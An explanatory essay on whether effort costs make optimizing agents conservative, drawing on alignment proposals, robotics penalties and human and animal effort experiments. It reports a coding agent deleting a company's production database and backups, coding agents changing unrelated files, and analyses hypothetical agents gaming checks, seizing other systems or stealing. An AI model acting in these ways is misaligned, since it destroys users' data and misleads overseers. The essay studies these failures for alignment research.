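# Effort costs as a source of conservative behavior in optimizing agents

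## What an effort cost is and what "conservative" can mean

An effort cost is a term in an agent's objective that lowers the agent's score as it uses more energy, force, steps or computation. Biologists use effort costs to explain why animals reach and walk at the speeds they do. Roboticists add them to training so that robots learn to avoid violent, jerky movements, and developers of language models penalize their systems for the amount of text they generate. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, suggest that a powerful system penalized for its effort might leave most of the world alone.

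An optimizing agent is anything that picks, from the courses of action open to it, the one that scores highest on some measure. That measure is its objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the core of the objective is the reward: a number that the designer's software gives the agent for what it does. Adding an effort cost turns the objective into

reward − λ × effort

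The effort price, λ (lambda), is the amount of reward the agent will give up to save one unit of effort. At λ = 0, the agent will give up no reward to save effort. Nobody writes down an objective for an animal, so biologists look for the value of λ that would make its behavior optimal.

A common example from robotics is Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, a simulated two-legged runner used to test learning algorithms. Its reward is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of the squares of its six motor commands, so λ is 0.1. This kind of penalty, computed from the agent's commands, is called an action penalty. Each command lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty can never exceed 0.6 per step. That equals the reward for moving at 0.6 meters per second, so the penalty hardly matters when the runner sprints. An action penalty is only a stand-in for energy, because a motor that strains against a wall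 without moving incurs the same penalty as one that swings a leg freely with the same torque.

### A price or a budget

A designer can also limit effort with a budget, so that the agent maximizes reward while keeping its total effort below a limit. An effort cost penalizes every unit of effort, including the first, but lets a large enough reward justify any amount, whereas a budget penalizes no effort up to the limit and allows none beyond it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, uses the language of budgets. It suggests that a record of the agreed limits on a task include a maximum cost and a latest finishing time.

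Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that designers with a firm requirement should state it as a limit rather than a penalty, because a penalty sets only how the system trades one goal against another, and the designer finds out afterwards what level results. In one of their examples, a neural network had to lose half its connections, and reaching that target by adjusting the penalty took seven full training runs. They accept penalties for soft preferences. Whether an effort cost expresses a soft preference depends on what the designer wants from it. Smoother robot motion is probably a soft preference, while keeping an AI system from seizing power is a firm requirement.

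### Exertion and impact

An effort cost lowers an agent's reward according to the effort it uses, while an impact penalty lowers it according to what the agent changes. The two have almost the same form, since both subtract λ times some quantity from the reward. In *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), that quantity is how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step. One of the paper's simulated worlds contains a crate that the agent can push irreversibly into a corner. The push takes one step, so a per-step effort cost is the same for it as for any other move. The impact penalty for the push is large, because the agent can no longer achieve any goal that needs the crate somewhere else.

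The same gap exists outside toy worlds. In April 2026 a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that serves car rental businesses, during a routine task. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's head, quoted by Tom's Hardware in *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), said the deletion took a single request to the hosting provider. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists a 30-hour outage. It is hard to think of a penalty on steps or computation that would have discouraged that one request.

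An agent can also put enormous effort into having a low impact. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, describes an AI system whose job is to paint one car pink while disturbing as little else as possible. Such a system might work as hard as it can to push its impact ever closer to zero. Mild optimization, the entry's main subject, is a third property, which means pursuing a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. A mild optimizer could still happen on a plan that takes little effort and covers the galaxies in pink cars.

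### Four meanings of "conservative"

People call an agent conservative for at least four different reasons.

- It acts less: fewer steps, weaker forces, less computation. The charge in Half Cheetah pushes in this direction.
- It changes less of the world. Turner and colleagues use the word roughly this way, for an agent that pursues its goal while preserving its ability to pursue others.
- It seeks fewer resources, such as money, computing power or access to other systems.
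- It takes fewer risks, as when it prefers a sure $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

OpenAI has separate rules for these properties. Its models may not accumulate computing power or credentials as an end in itself, should minimize side effects, and should avoid significant risks that nobody has approved. OpenAI would have little reason to list all three if it thought that one of them ensured the others.

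An agent can be conservative in one sense without being conservative in another. An agent that skips the test of a backup before wiping a disk has acted less and taken a greater risk. Avoiding risk can also lead an agent to take resources that aren't its own. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) proposes training AI systems to value wealth w at 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α makes the value of extra dollars fall faster. Suppose an agent can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With α at 0.01 it cooperates. With α above roughly 0.07 it steals, because a more risk-averse agent cares mostly about being sure to get something. So a finding that a cost makes an agent avoid gambles is no evidence that the agent won't steal, and a finding that a robot uses less torque is no evidence that it will avoid gambles or won't steal.

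*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) concerns coding agents that finish the stated task but also do things the user never sanctioned. In the tests for *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks and left behind unrequested test and drafting scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. A penalty per step might well reduce the number of scripts, since writing them takes steps. But the same tests also showed agents acting before they had read the code their task depended on, and the penalty would encourage this because reading takes steps too.

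### The hope that laziness makes AI safe

Richard Henage's *Laziness in AI* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong, states the larger hope most simply. Henage starts from the common worry that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gain power, since power makes the system more likely to succeed and harder to interfere with. Even a system with only human intelligence would therefore want more computing power, money, contacts and protection against shutdown. Yet ordinary people have goals too, and they seldom behave like this. Henage attributes the difference to motivation, since people like comfort, fear hard work and tend to do what everyone else is doing. Henage therefore suggests making AI lazy, with "harsh utility penalties for doing hard work, especially hard work right now."

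In one scheme he sketches, half of what the system values at any moment depends on its not working above some threshold during the next hour. A system that rests has secured 50% of its total after one hour, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

The details of the scheme have problems. If the hours go on forever, the shares add up to the whole and leave nothing for the task. Suppose instead that the task is worth a further 1% and needs one hour of hard work. Working hard forfeits 50% in the first hour and about 1.6% in the sixth, so the system rests until the seventh hour, when the forfeit falls to about 0.8%, and then does the work. The scheme delays the hard work but doesn't prevent it. Work below the threshold forfeits nothing at any hour, and a nine-second request to a hosting provider would surely fall below it. Henage offered the scheme as a sketch and asked readers whether it was "an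 insanely bad idea," so the arithmetic should not count too heavily against the general idea.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the premise that AI systems with very different goals would converge on seeking power. He argues that none of the leading defenses of this claim establishes it in a form strong enough to support the fear of human disempowerment. If he is right, there is less power-seeking for an effort cost to prevent. It is also open to doubt whether laziness is what keeps people from seeking power. Forethought thinks it plausible that risk aversion is a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world, since most would rather keep a decent life than stake it on a small chance of ruling everyone. Everyday observation cannot settle which explanation is right, because a coup is both laborious and dangerous for a human. The answer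 matters to a designer because, if fear of losing is what restrains people, an effort cost copies the wrong trait.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, replies more bluntly that being lazy is different from being easily satisfied. Someone without grand ambitions may well agree to wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offers to do it, because only the effort involved had held them back. A more intelligent agent with more resources gets more done for the same effort, and a lazy one may even find it easiest to build a harder-working helper.

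Still, an effort cost does stop one kind of excess. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* retells the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broomstick fills a cauldron and then keeps pouring until the workshop floods. A broomstick that maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full can never be certain that it is, since its cameras might be faulty, so one more bucket always helps a little. If a bucket takes one unit of effort and raises the probability by 0.0001, an effort cost with any λ above 0.0001 ends the pouring. This prevents the flood because flooding the workshop takes a great many buckets.

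Jon Garcia relies on a similar fact in a comment under Henage's post. He imagines an AI system that values smiling faces and could either speak kindly to everybody or wire up everyone's facial muscles. He suggests that if the system counted the joules each plan required, it would choose the kind words, because the wiring takes far more energy. That may be right, but an effort cost makes an agent conservative only if sweeping actions, the ones that change much of the world or gather much power over it, take the agent a lot of effort.

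### Four plans and one price

A small example shows this dependence exactly. An agent can do nothing, take a shortcut that passes the automatic check without delivering what the designer wanted, do the work carefully, or carry out a sweeping plan that takes over other systems to raise the measured reward slightly further. The table gives each plan's measured reward and effort, and its score, reward − λ × effort, at four values of λ.

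| Plan | Reward | Effort | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Shortcut | 8 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.5 | **6** | −2 |
| Careful work | 10 | 3 | 9.7 | **8.5** | 4 | −20 |
| Sweeping plan | 11 | 8 | **10.2** | 7 | −5 | −69 |

The sweeping plan gets 1 more unit of reward than careful work but takes 5 more units of effort, so the agent chooses it only when λ is below 0.2. Careful work gets 2 more units of reward than the shortcut for 2 more units of effort, so the agent chooses it when λ is between 0.2 and 1. Between 1 and 8 the agent takes the shortcut, and above 8 it does nothing. A designer who sets λ between 1 and 8 by mistake may not notice, because the shortcut still gets a measured reward of 8.

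The band from 0.2 to 1 is also generous. If careful work had earned 9 instead of 10, the band would have run only from 0.4 to 0.5, and nobody knows these numbers beforehand. At 8.5 the band disappears, and the agent jumps straight from the sweeping plan to the shortcut as λ rises past about 0.43. A budget of at least 3 but less than 8 units would still select careful work. Ramirez and colleagues describe the general pattern, which is that no fixed price picks a point below the straight line joining two other options on a plot of reward against effort. Careful work now lies below the line that joins the shortcut to the sweeping plan.

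Now suppose careful work earns 10 again, but the effort of the sweeping plan falls from 8 to 2. This might happen because the agent has become more capable or because somebody has given it administrator access. The sweeping plan now earns more than careful work and takes less effort, so careful work is not the best choice at any λ. The agent chooses the sweeping plan when λ is below 3, takes the shortcut when λ is between 3 and 8, and again does nothing when λ is above 8. An effort budget fails here too, because any limit that allows the 3 units of careful work also allows the 2 units of the sweeping plan.

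## How energy cost sets the speed of reaching and walking

The rewards and efforts of the four plans in the table are invented, but physiologists can measure the effort of an arm movement in joules and then check whether people move at the speed that takes the least energy. In *A Representation of Effort in Decision-Making and Motor Control*, Shadmehr, Huang and Ahmed (2016) took such measurements for reaching and used them in a single formula for which movement a person chooses and how fast they make it.

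### The energy of a reach

Fifteen adults sat holding the handle of a robotic arm and moved a cursor between two circles, over 10, 20 or 30 centimeters and at five set speeds. A cradle supported the forearm, so the measurements excluded the energy needed to hold the arm up. The participants had fasted overnight and wore a nose clip while breathing through a mouthpiece connected to a gas analyzer. The researchers calculated how fast each person used energy from the oxygen they took in and the carbon dioxide they gave off. A single reach is too brief to measure this way, so the participants repeated the same reach for about five minutes at a time, and the researchers used data from the last three. They then subtracted the energy each person used while sitting still.

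The energy e of one reach turned out to follow the equation

e = a·m·T + b·m·dⁱ / T^(j−1)

Here T is the duration of the reach in seconds, d is its distance in meters, and m is the effective mass of the arm, about 2 kilograms. The constants that fit the equation to the measurements are a = 15 joules per second per kilogram, b = 77, i = 1.1 and j = 2.7. Shadmehr and colleagues use j = 3 in their simulations, as does *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight* (2026), which applies their formula to reaching without gravity. The calculations below also use j = 3.

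For a reach of 10 centimeters, the equation then becomes e = 30T + 12.2/T². The first term grows with duration because a moving arm uses extra energy for as long as it moves. The second shrinks with duration because a slower reach needs weaker forces. A reach of 0.4 seconds uses about 88 joules, and a reach of 2 seconds uses about 63. Energy use is lowest, at about 42 joules, when the reach lasts 0.93 seconds. Walking energy, a·m·T + b·m·d²/T, has different constants but also has a minimum for the same reason.

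Many models of movement instead use a penalty on squared force, much like Half Cheetah's action penalty on squared motor commands. Making the same movement in half the time takes four times the force at every point along the way. The squared force is then sixteen times as large but lasts half as long, so the total penalty is eight times as large. Slowing the movement therefore always lowers the penalty, and no finite duration minimizes it.

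### Reward minus energy, divided by time

Energy alone cannot set the speed of a movement, since people and other animals move faster toward things they want more. Motor neuroscientists use "vigor" to mean the speed of a movement relative to its distance. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* (2026) reports two reaching experiments, with 42 and 22 people, in which vigor rose as a reward became more likely.

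Shadmehr and colleagues therefore propose that people choose the movement with the highest utility J, where

J = (α − e) / (1 + γT)

The reward α is in joules, like the energy. The constant γ sets how fast value fades with delay. At γ = 1, which the paper uses for reaching, anything that arrives after one second counts for half. The formula subtracts energy from reward joule for joule, so the weight on effort, λ, is 1. Doubling the reward would change the best speed exactly as halving λ would.

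The next table gives the best duration for a 10-centimeter reach at three rewards. The paper's simulations use rewards of 500 and 1,000 joules.

| Reward (J) | Best duration (s) | Energy spent (J) | Utility | Utility at the cheapest duration, 0.93 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 45 | 32 | 30 |
| 500 | 0.42 | 81 | 294 | 237 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 123 | 660 | 495 |

When the reward rises from 500 to 1,000 joules, the person uses another 42 joules to arrive about a tenth of a second sooner. That is as much energy as an entire reach takes at the most energy-efficient speed. The forces on the arm increase by roughly 65%.

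If a reach takes less than 0.93 seconds, slowing it by a few milliseconds saves a little energy but delays the whole gain from the reach, α − e. The best duration is the one at which the saving and the loss from delay are equal. At 0.93 seconds, slowing down saves no more energy, but delay still lowers utility as long as the reward is larger than the 42 joules spent. So the best reach is faster than the one that uses the least energy whenever the reach is worth making. If the reward is below 42 joules, every duration has a negative utility and the person does better to sit still.

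Without the energy term, the best duration would be zero. Only the effort cost slows the reach in this formula, and how much it does so depends on the reward. How the formula combines effort and reward also matters. Earlier models of choice often multiplied the reward by a factor that shrinks as effort grows. In those models, doubling the reward doubles the utility of every speed, so the best speed doesn't change, whereas people and animals do change their speed when the reward changes.

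The formula fits several older experiments. An arm is harder to accelerate along the line of the forearm than across it, about three times harder in the posture used in one of these experiments. People in that experiment could take as long as they liked, and their reaches peaked at about 55 centimeters per second in the easier directions and 35 in the harder ones. The formula's predictions correlated with their speeds at 0.83. When people could choose between two targets at the same distance, they picked the one in the easier direction on around 80% of trials.

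These fits are less impressive than they seem. The experiments offered no reward with a known value in joules, so the researchers chose the values that fit best, 310 joules for the speeds and 100 joules for the choices of direction and target.

The formula divides both reward and effort by time, which implies that a long exertion feels hardly worse than a moderately long one. This roughly matches what volunteers reported when they compared steady pushes. Beyond about half a second, they judged holding a force for longer to be about as effortful as holding the same force briefly. The formula also fits starlings' choices between walking and flying to food.

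### How people value effort

Subtracting energy use, in joules, from reward assumes that people dislike effort in proportion to the energy it uses. Summerside and Ahmed (2021), in *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort*, tested this assumption with 20 adults. They first made hundreds of reaches, 20 centimeters out and back, while a robotic handle resisted them at one of five levels and a gas analyzer measured their energy use.

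They then made 150 choices between a certain prospect and a gamble. The certain prospect was five minutes of reaching against no resistance. The gamble might be a 63% chance of five minutes against strong resistance and a 37% chance of sitting quietly. At the end, each participant had to carry out three of their choices, with dice to settle the gambles.

Summerside and Ahmed described how bad x joules of effort feels as x raised to some power, after correcting for people's habit of misjudging probabilities. Doubling the energy feels twice as bad if the power is 1 and four times as bad if it is 2. The average power across participants was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.21), so doubling the energy felt just over twice as bad. About as many people overvalued effort as undervalued it. For 13 of the 20 participants, a power fitted to the individual described their choices better than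 a power of exactly 1. Eight of these had a power above 1 and five had a power below it.

A constant weight on effort thus describes the average person reasonably well, at least for light, everyday movements. The experiment can't be used to estimate how large that weight is, because it offered no reward that participants could trade against effort.

Earlier studies had found that the cost of effort grows almost with the square of the effort. Summerside and Ahmed point out that some of those studies measured effort as force, and that energy use grows slightly faster than force. Others included nearly maximal exertion, where pain and fatigue may add to the cost. In Summerside and Ahmed's own data, a participant's energy use predicted their choices less well than the group's average did, which fits poorly with the idea that people keep track of their energy. Perhaps the individual measurements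 were noisy.

### Changing the cost of a step

Evolution and years of practice may have given people an efficient gait, so they could walk efficiently without responding to energy use. *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking* (Selinger, O'Connor and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people would adjust on the spot when the energy needed for different gaits changed. Subjects walked on a treadmill at 1.25 meters per second, wearing motorized exoskeletons that could resist knee bending. The resistance increased with the number of steps per second on one day, so that slower stepping used the least energy, and decreased with it on another, so that quicker stepping did.

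For the first 12 minutes the subjects kept stepping at about 1.8 steps per second, although a small change would have saved them energy. The researchers then had them try a wide range of step rates for 15 minutes, partly on their own and partly to a metronome. Afterward, when quick steps took extra energy, the subjects settled on a rate 5.7% below their old one and used 8.1% less energy than they would have at the old rate. When slow steps took extra energy, they settled on a rate 6.9% above the old one and saved 4.0%.

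In some trials the metronome held the subjects at a step rate with very little resistance from the exoskeleton. When the metronome stopped, they moved within seconds to a rate at which the exoskeleton resisted them more but walking used less energy overall, so they were not just avoiding the resistance. Selinger and colleagues take the speed of this response to mean that the subjects were predicting which gait would use the least energy, since the body's known direct sensors of energy use are too slow to explain it.

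An optimizer can respond only to a difference in energy cost that it has found, and these walkers needed prompting to find it. McAllister, Chen and Selinger (2025) review later work in *Behavioural energetics in human locomotion* and report that people whose gait is naturally variable are more likely to discover the lower-energy gait on their own. Researchers have since reproduced the main result by changing the energy cost of step width and of uneven steps. The evidence is weaker for walking over ordinary ground, where speed and terrain vary, and for devices that pull at the waist.

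The review also describes cases in which people use more energy than they need to. Cyclists prefer to pedal about twice as fast as the most economical rate, though this uses only around 5% more energy. People told to relax while walking downhill use less energy than they normally do. Models suggest that the relaxed gait is less stable, so walkers seem to use extra energy to lower their risk of falling. Here the more cautious gait takes more effort, so a larger penalty on effort would presumably favor the riskier one.

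### Costlier movements with mixed effects

Shadmehr and colleagues suggest that the choice of an action and the choice of its speed depend on the same utility. If so, a rise in the energy cost of movement might also change how people decide and how soon they start to move. Saleri Lunazzi, Reynaud and Thura (2021), in *Dissociating the Impact of Movement Time and Energy Costs on Decision-Making*, looked for such changes in 31 people and found few consistent ones.

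The subjects watched 15 tokens jump one at a time into one of two circles, guessed which circle would end up with more, and reported the guess by reaching to a target. In the reference condition, the target was 6 centimeters away. In the effort condition, it was 12 centimeters away and they had to reach it in the same time, which doubled their peak speed. In the time condition, they covered the 12 centimeters at about the original speed, which nearly doubled the duration of the reach.

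A simpler task, in which a signal told the subjects where and when to move, measured how quickly they started. With the more energetic movements, 23 of the 31 reacted about as fast as before and seven reacted faster. Thirteen people took as long as before to make their guesses, eight took longer and ten took less time. Longer movements had a clearer effect, slowing the reactions of 21 people. Fourteen people made their guesses faster, perhaps to make up for some of the lost time.

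This counts against the idea that effortful movement makes people hesitant in general. It is weaker evidence about the speed of movement, because the experimenters set the speed. Within each condition, both targets also took the same energy to reach, so hesitating could not have saved any. The energy condition was also milder than the time condition. Using the 2016 equation for the energy of each reach, the researchers estimate that the energy condition lowered the rate of reward from 74 to 70 joules per second, while the time condition lowered it to 63.

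### Separating energy from accuracy and time

Faster reaches are less accurate, so people might slow down with a heavy load to avoid missing rather than to save energy. Bruening, Courter and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the effects of metabolic cost and accuracy on movement speed*, separated the two explanations by adding weights at the hand. They first measured the energy people used for 10-centimeter reaches with up to 9.1 kilograms added. Energy rose roughly in proportion to mass, as the 2016 study had assumed without varying the mass.

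Other participants then reached at whatever speed they liked. A reach took 0.78 seconds with no added weight and 0.90 seconds with 3.6 kilograms, an increase of 16%. When the target was a thin arc that demanded more accuracy, people moved more slowly overall, but the same weight slowed them by 15%. When they only had to pass through a wide zone, with no cursor to watch, the weight slowed them by 23%. Weight slowed people even when accuracy hardly mattered, which is good evidence that the energy cost causes the slowing.

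In the measurements of Bruening and colleagues, a reach without added weight uses the least energy when it takes 0.66 seconds. Surprisingly, people moved more slowly than that, whereas the 2016 account has them moving faster than the energy minimum. Much of the conflict seems to come from how the two groups count energy. Bruening and colleagues count all the energy a person uses during the reach, including the 73 joules per second that the body burns at rest, while Shadmehr and colleagues subtract the resting part. Including it adds more energy to slow movements and so shifts the minimum toward faster ones. Subtracting 73 joules per second from the curve that Bruening and colleagues fitted puts the minimum at about 0.84 seconds, and people move slightly faster than that, as in the 2016 account.

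Walking research has the same ambiguity. According to McAllister and colleagues, most studies find that people walk at the speed that minimizes total energy per meter, while some find a better match when they leave out the energy used at rest. Because there are two possible minima and the measurements are noisy, a wide range of speeds can appear optimal.

To explain their data, Bruening and colleagues multiply the reward by the chance of hitting the target, subtract the energy used, and divide by the total time, including reaction time. The reward that fits best is 57 joules, less than the roughly 80 joules of total energy in a reach, so the numerator is negative. Dividing by time therefore favors slower reaches, because they spread the loss over more time. This is the opposite of the effect in the table above. With the same reward, the formula predicted a reach time of 0.88 seconds for the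 thin target, and people took 0.85 seconds. A version without any penalty for time predicted this much less accurately.

People also weigh time against energy when they walk. Carlisle and Kuo (2023), in *Optimization of energy and time predicts dynamic speeds for human walking*, had ten people walk short distances of up to 12.7 meters, starting and ending at rest. The walkers sped up and slowed down gradually, went faster on longer walks, and reached an average top speed of 1.52 meters per second. If they had minimized energy per meter, they would have accelerated to 1.25 meters per second at once and held that speed.

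A model that adds a fixed penalty per second to the total energy of the walk reproduces this pattern. The penalty that fits the average walker about equals the body's resting rate of energy use. For a 70-kilogram person, that means using about 86 extra joules to save a second. The slowest walker's speed implied a penalty of about zero, and the fastest walker's implied one about twice the average.

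A penalty on time favors faster movement, while a penalty on energy favors slower movement, down to the speed that uses the least energy. For an artificial agent, a penalty on each step acts more like a penalty on time than one on exertion, though both count as effort costs.

*The value of time in the invigoration of human movements* (Verdel, Bruneau and colleagues, 2023) shows most clearly that people will exert effort to save time. Twelve people wore an exoskeleton that moved the forearm up or down to a target by itself, at speeds ranging from their usual pace to six times slower. It also guided the arm near the target, so accuracy was not a concern. On the way up, participants could relax and let the machine lift the arm, and it resisted them if they tried to move faster. On the way down, they could move faster by letting the arm hang, because the arm's weight pushed the machine along.

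Going down, the participants stayed almost inactive and let gravity save them time. Going up, all twelve spent substantial energy to move faster than the slower settings, although they did not quite reach their usual pace. The lazy person Henage has in mind would have saved that energy. An effort cost makes people move more slowly and gently, which is conservative only in the sense that they act less. They still spend the energy when a reward, or just a few seconds of their time, is worth more to them.

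## Foraging animals that wait, gamble or give up when effort rises

In most of those experiments, the experimenter set the task and people could adjust only how they moved. Animals looking for food also decide how long to work, what to work for and whether to work at all. The effort required affects these decisions too, and some animals respond to higher effort by working longer or taking bigger risks.

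### Marmosets that save up before eating

In *Effort cost of harvest affects decisions and movement vigor of marmosets*, Hage, Jang and colleagues (2023) had two marmosets (small monkeys) earn food in one stage of a task and eat it in another. Each successful trial, which took three quick eye movements to targets on a screen, added a drop of apple sauce and monkey chow to a narrow tube near the mouth. A marmoset could stop at any time and lick out the food that had collected. In a typical round it worked for about ten seconds, succeeded in four or five of about eight trials, and then licked for about six seconds. Only around 30% of the licks aimed at the tube reached food.

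The researchers put the tube close to the mouth on some days and farther away on others, which made licking harder but left the eye movements just as easy. With the tube farther away, both animals completed more trials before they began to eat, so each meal started with more food in the tube. They also licked more slowly for the distance covered and, more surprisingly, moved their eyes more slowly while earning food. Each animal took part in 56 sessions of roughly 250 rounds, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, though two animals are a small sample to generalize from.

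Hage and colleagues had predicted most of this from a formula much like the 2016 one for reaching, in which the animal maximizes food minus effort, divided by time. For a round of n trials and m licks, that rate is

J = [αpn·(1 − 1/(1 + qm)) − cm − wn²] / (Sn + Tm)

Here α is the value of the food from one successful trial, p is the share of trials that succeed, and q is the share of licks that reach food. A lick takes effort c and time T, a trial takes time S, and w sets how much effort the trials take. The term 1 − 1/(1 + qm) is the share of the stored food that the animal gets out with m licks. If q is 0.3, ten licks get out 75% of the food in the tube, so they bring twice as much food from a tube twice as full. The more effort a lick takes, the more worthwhile it is to fill the tube first. In the simulation, the best work period is four trials when a lick takes 0.5 units of effort, and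 longer when it takes 2.

The formula assumes that the effort of working grows with the square of n, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If effort grew in proportion to n, and the reward from each trial outweighed its effort, a longer work period would always give a higher rate and the animal should never stop to eat.

The speed of licking comes from a second equation, c = d²/T + kT, where d is the distance to the tube and k is a constant. Nobody had measured the energy of a lick, so the researchers assumed a curve with the same shape as those for reaching and walking. A lick uses the least energy when its speed, d/T, equals √k. The speed that maximizes J is √(k + J), which is faster whenever J is positive. A distant tube lowers J, so the animal has less reason to use extra energy to save time. The same reasoning could explain the slower eye movements, although the formula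 treats the time they take as fixed.

Hunger should raise α, which should make the animals work longer and move faster. On days when the marmosets weighed less than usual, they worked longer and licked faster, but their eye movements did not consistently speed up. The formula also predicts that an animal will make fewer licks and leave more food behind when the tube is farther away, but one marmoset made about as many licks as when the tube was closer, and the other made more. Hage and colleagues point out that their formula covers a single round and does not account for the tube's limited capacity.

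When harvesting took more effort, the marmosets thus moved more gently but also gathered a larger store before using any of it. Their activity did not fall across the board because only one part of the job had become more effortful.

### Gambling when energy runs short

*Intersection of effort and risk* (Miller, Thomé and Cowen, 2013) reviews evidence that animals may also take more risks when effort rises or their energy reserves fall, switching from steady to variable sources of food. Juncos, small songbirds, prefer a variable supply of seeds to a constant one when the air gets colder and they need more energy to keep warm. Rats fed low-calorie food choose variable rewards more often than rats fed high-calorie food. In the most direct test of effort, rats that ran on a wheel against a resistance of 120 grams preferred variable rewards, compared with rats that ran against 50 grams.

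Biologists usually explain this with the energy-budget rule, under which an animal should gamble when it would starve by taking the safe option. Suppose a bird can make ten more feeder visits before dark and will die overnight unless it collects enough seeds. A steady feeder gives one seed per visit. A variable feeder gives two seeds or none, with equal chances, so it also gives one on average. The table shows the bird's chance of surviving the night with each feeder.

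| Seeds needed | Steady feeder | Variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 83% |
| 12 | 0% | 38% |
| 16 | 0% | 5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% |

A bird that needs 8 seeds to survive should use the steady feeder. Suppose the flight to either feeder becomes harder, so that each visit burns an extra 0.4 seeds' worth of energy. The bird now needs 12 seeds, which only the variable feeder might provide. Its aim hasn't changed, but because of the extra effort, the steady feeder no longer provides enough for it to survive.

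The bird gambles because it needs a threshold amount of energy to survive, and effort uses up that energy. Without the threshold, an agent that maximized reward − λ × effort, with reward counted in seeds, would be indifferent between the two feeders at any λ, because they give the same average reward for the same effort.

Evidence for the rule is mixed. Miller and colleagues themselves cite a study of starlings as a counterexample. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice chose between a safe and a risky supply of sugar water with the same average payoff. Mice with free access to food and water chose the two equally often, while mice deprived of either food or water avoided the risky one. This is the reverse of what the rule predicts if a deprived mouse counts as short of energy.

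The table suggests how to resolve this. A bird that needs no seeds is indifferent, and a bird that needs 8 prefers the steady feeder, so moderate need makes a bird more cautious and only desperate need makes it gamble. Laboratory mice that get hungry but never come close to starving may resemble the bird that needs 8. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes a similar revision of the rule by Lim and colleagues, in which animals become indifferent again at both very low and very high energy budgets. The revised rule is more plausible but harder to refute, because almost any result fits it unless the experimenter knows the animal's threshold.

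Garcia and Wikenheiser (2025), in *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, varied how much food the surroundings offered. Four rats moved between two arenas where sugar pellets arrived less and less often the longer a rat stayed. One arena delivered single pellets, and the other, riskier arena delivered two at a time but half as often. Each time a rat changed arenas, it had to wait in a corridor for 5 seconds in some sessions and 30 in others. With the short wait, the rats spent less time in the riskier arena. With the long wait, which cut their earnings from about 70 pellets a session to 61, they spent equal time in both.

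Garcia and Wikenheiser say this result contradicts the energy-budget rule, although the rule predicts more tolerance of risk in poorer surroundings. The rats never preferred the risky arena, but they also had no reason to fear starvation, because the researchers fed them outside the task. The wait also required time rather than exertion. Across the experiments, more effort does not consistently push animals toward or away from risk. It can make an animal gamble, most plausibly when the animal would otherwise miss a threshold it has to reach.

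Effort can even make a reward more attractive. Miller and colleagues mention pigeons that prefer colored lights they associate with hard work, and mice that work hard for a low-calorie food and then come to prefer it to a richer one. The researchers suggest that exertion releases dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and that this strengthens what the animal learns about the reward.

### Rats that settle for the smaller meal

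Dopamine is central to experiments on animals that give up. In *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics*, Salamone, Correa and colleagues (2018) review many that use a T-shaped maze. One arm holds four food pellets behind a barrier that the rat must climb, and the other holds two pellets with no barrier. Healthy rats usually climb. If researchers deplete the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain involved in motivation, the rats choose the two easy pellets more often.

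The rats can still climb, and they still want food. When the easy arm is empty, they climb the barrier for the four pellets, and when neither arm has a barrier, they choose four pellets over two. If every pellet is worth the same to the rat, these choices put bounds on how much it values avoiding a climb. If it prefers two pellets without a barrier to four behind one, avoiding the climb must be worth more than two pellets. If it climbs when the other arm is empty, avoiding the climb must be worth less than four. The upper bound is slightly uncertain, because the experiments modeled in *A Neural Circuit Mechanism for the Involvements of Dopamine in Effort-Related Choices* found a mild, temporary weakening of the preference for the barrier arm even when the other arm was empty.

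Damage to the front of the brain has a similar effect. In *The role of rat medial frontal cortex in effort-based decision making* (2002), rats chose the larger reward behind the barrier on almost every trial before surgery and the smaller one on almost every trial after it. They went back to the larger reward when the researchers put an identical barrier in the other arm, lowered the barrier or increased the difference in food. These results would be expected if the damage made the rats weigh effort more heavily. With a second barrier, both arms require the same effort, so effort no longer favors the smaller reward. A lower barrier or a larger difference in food makes the climb worthwhile again.

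Later work narrowed the brain region responsible mainly to the anterior cingulate cortex. Holec, Pirot and Euston (2014), in *Not all effort is equal*, damaged this area in nine rats and gave eight others sham surgery. The rats could climb a 35.6-centimeter wire mesh wall for 0.24 milliliters of a chocolate-flavored drink or walk to 0.02 milliliters of it. Before surgery, the nine rats climbed on 86% of trials. On the first day of testing afterward, they climbed on 24%, compared with 82% for the sham group.

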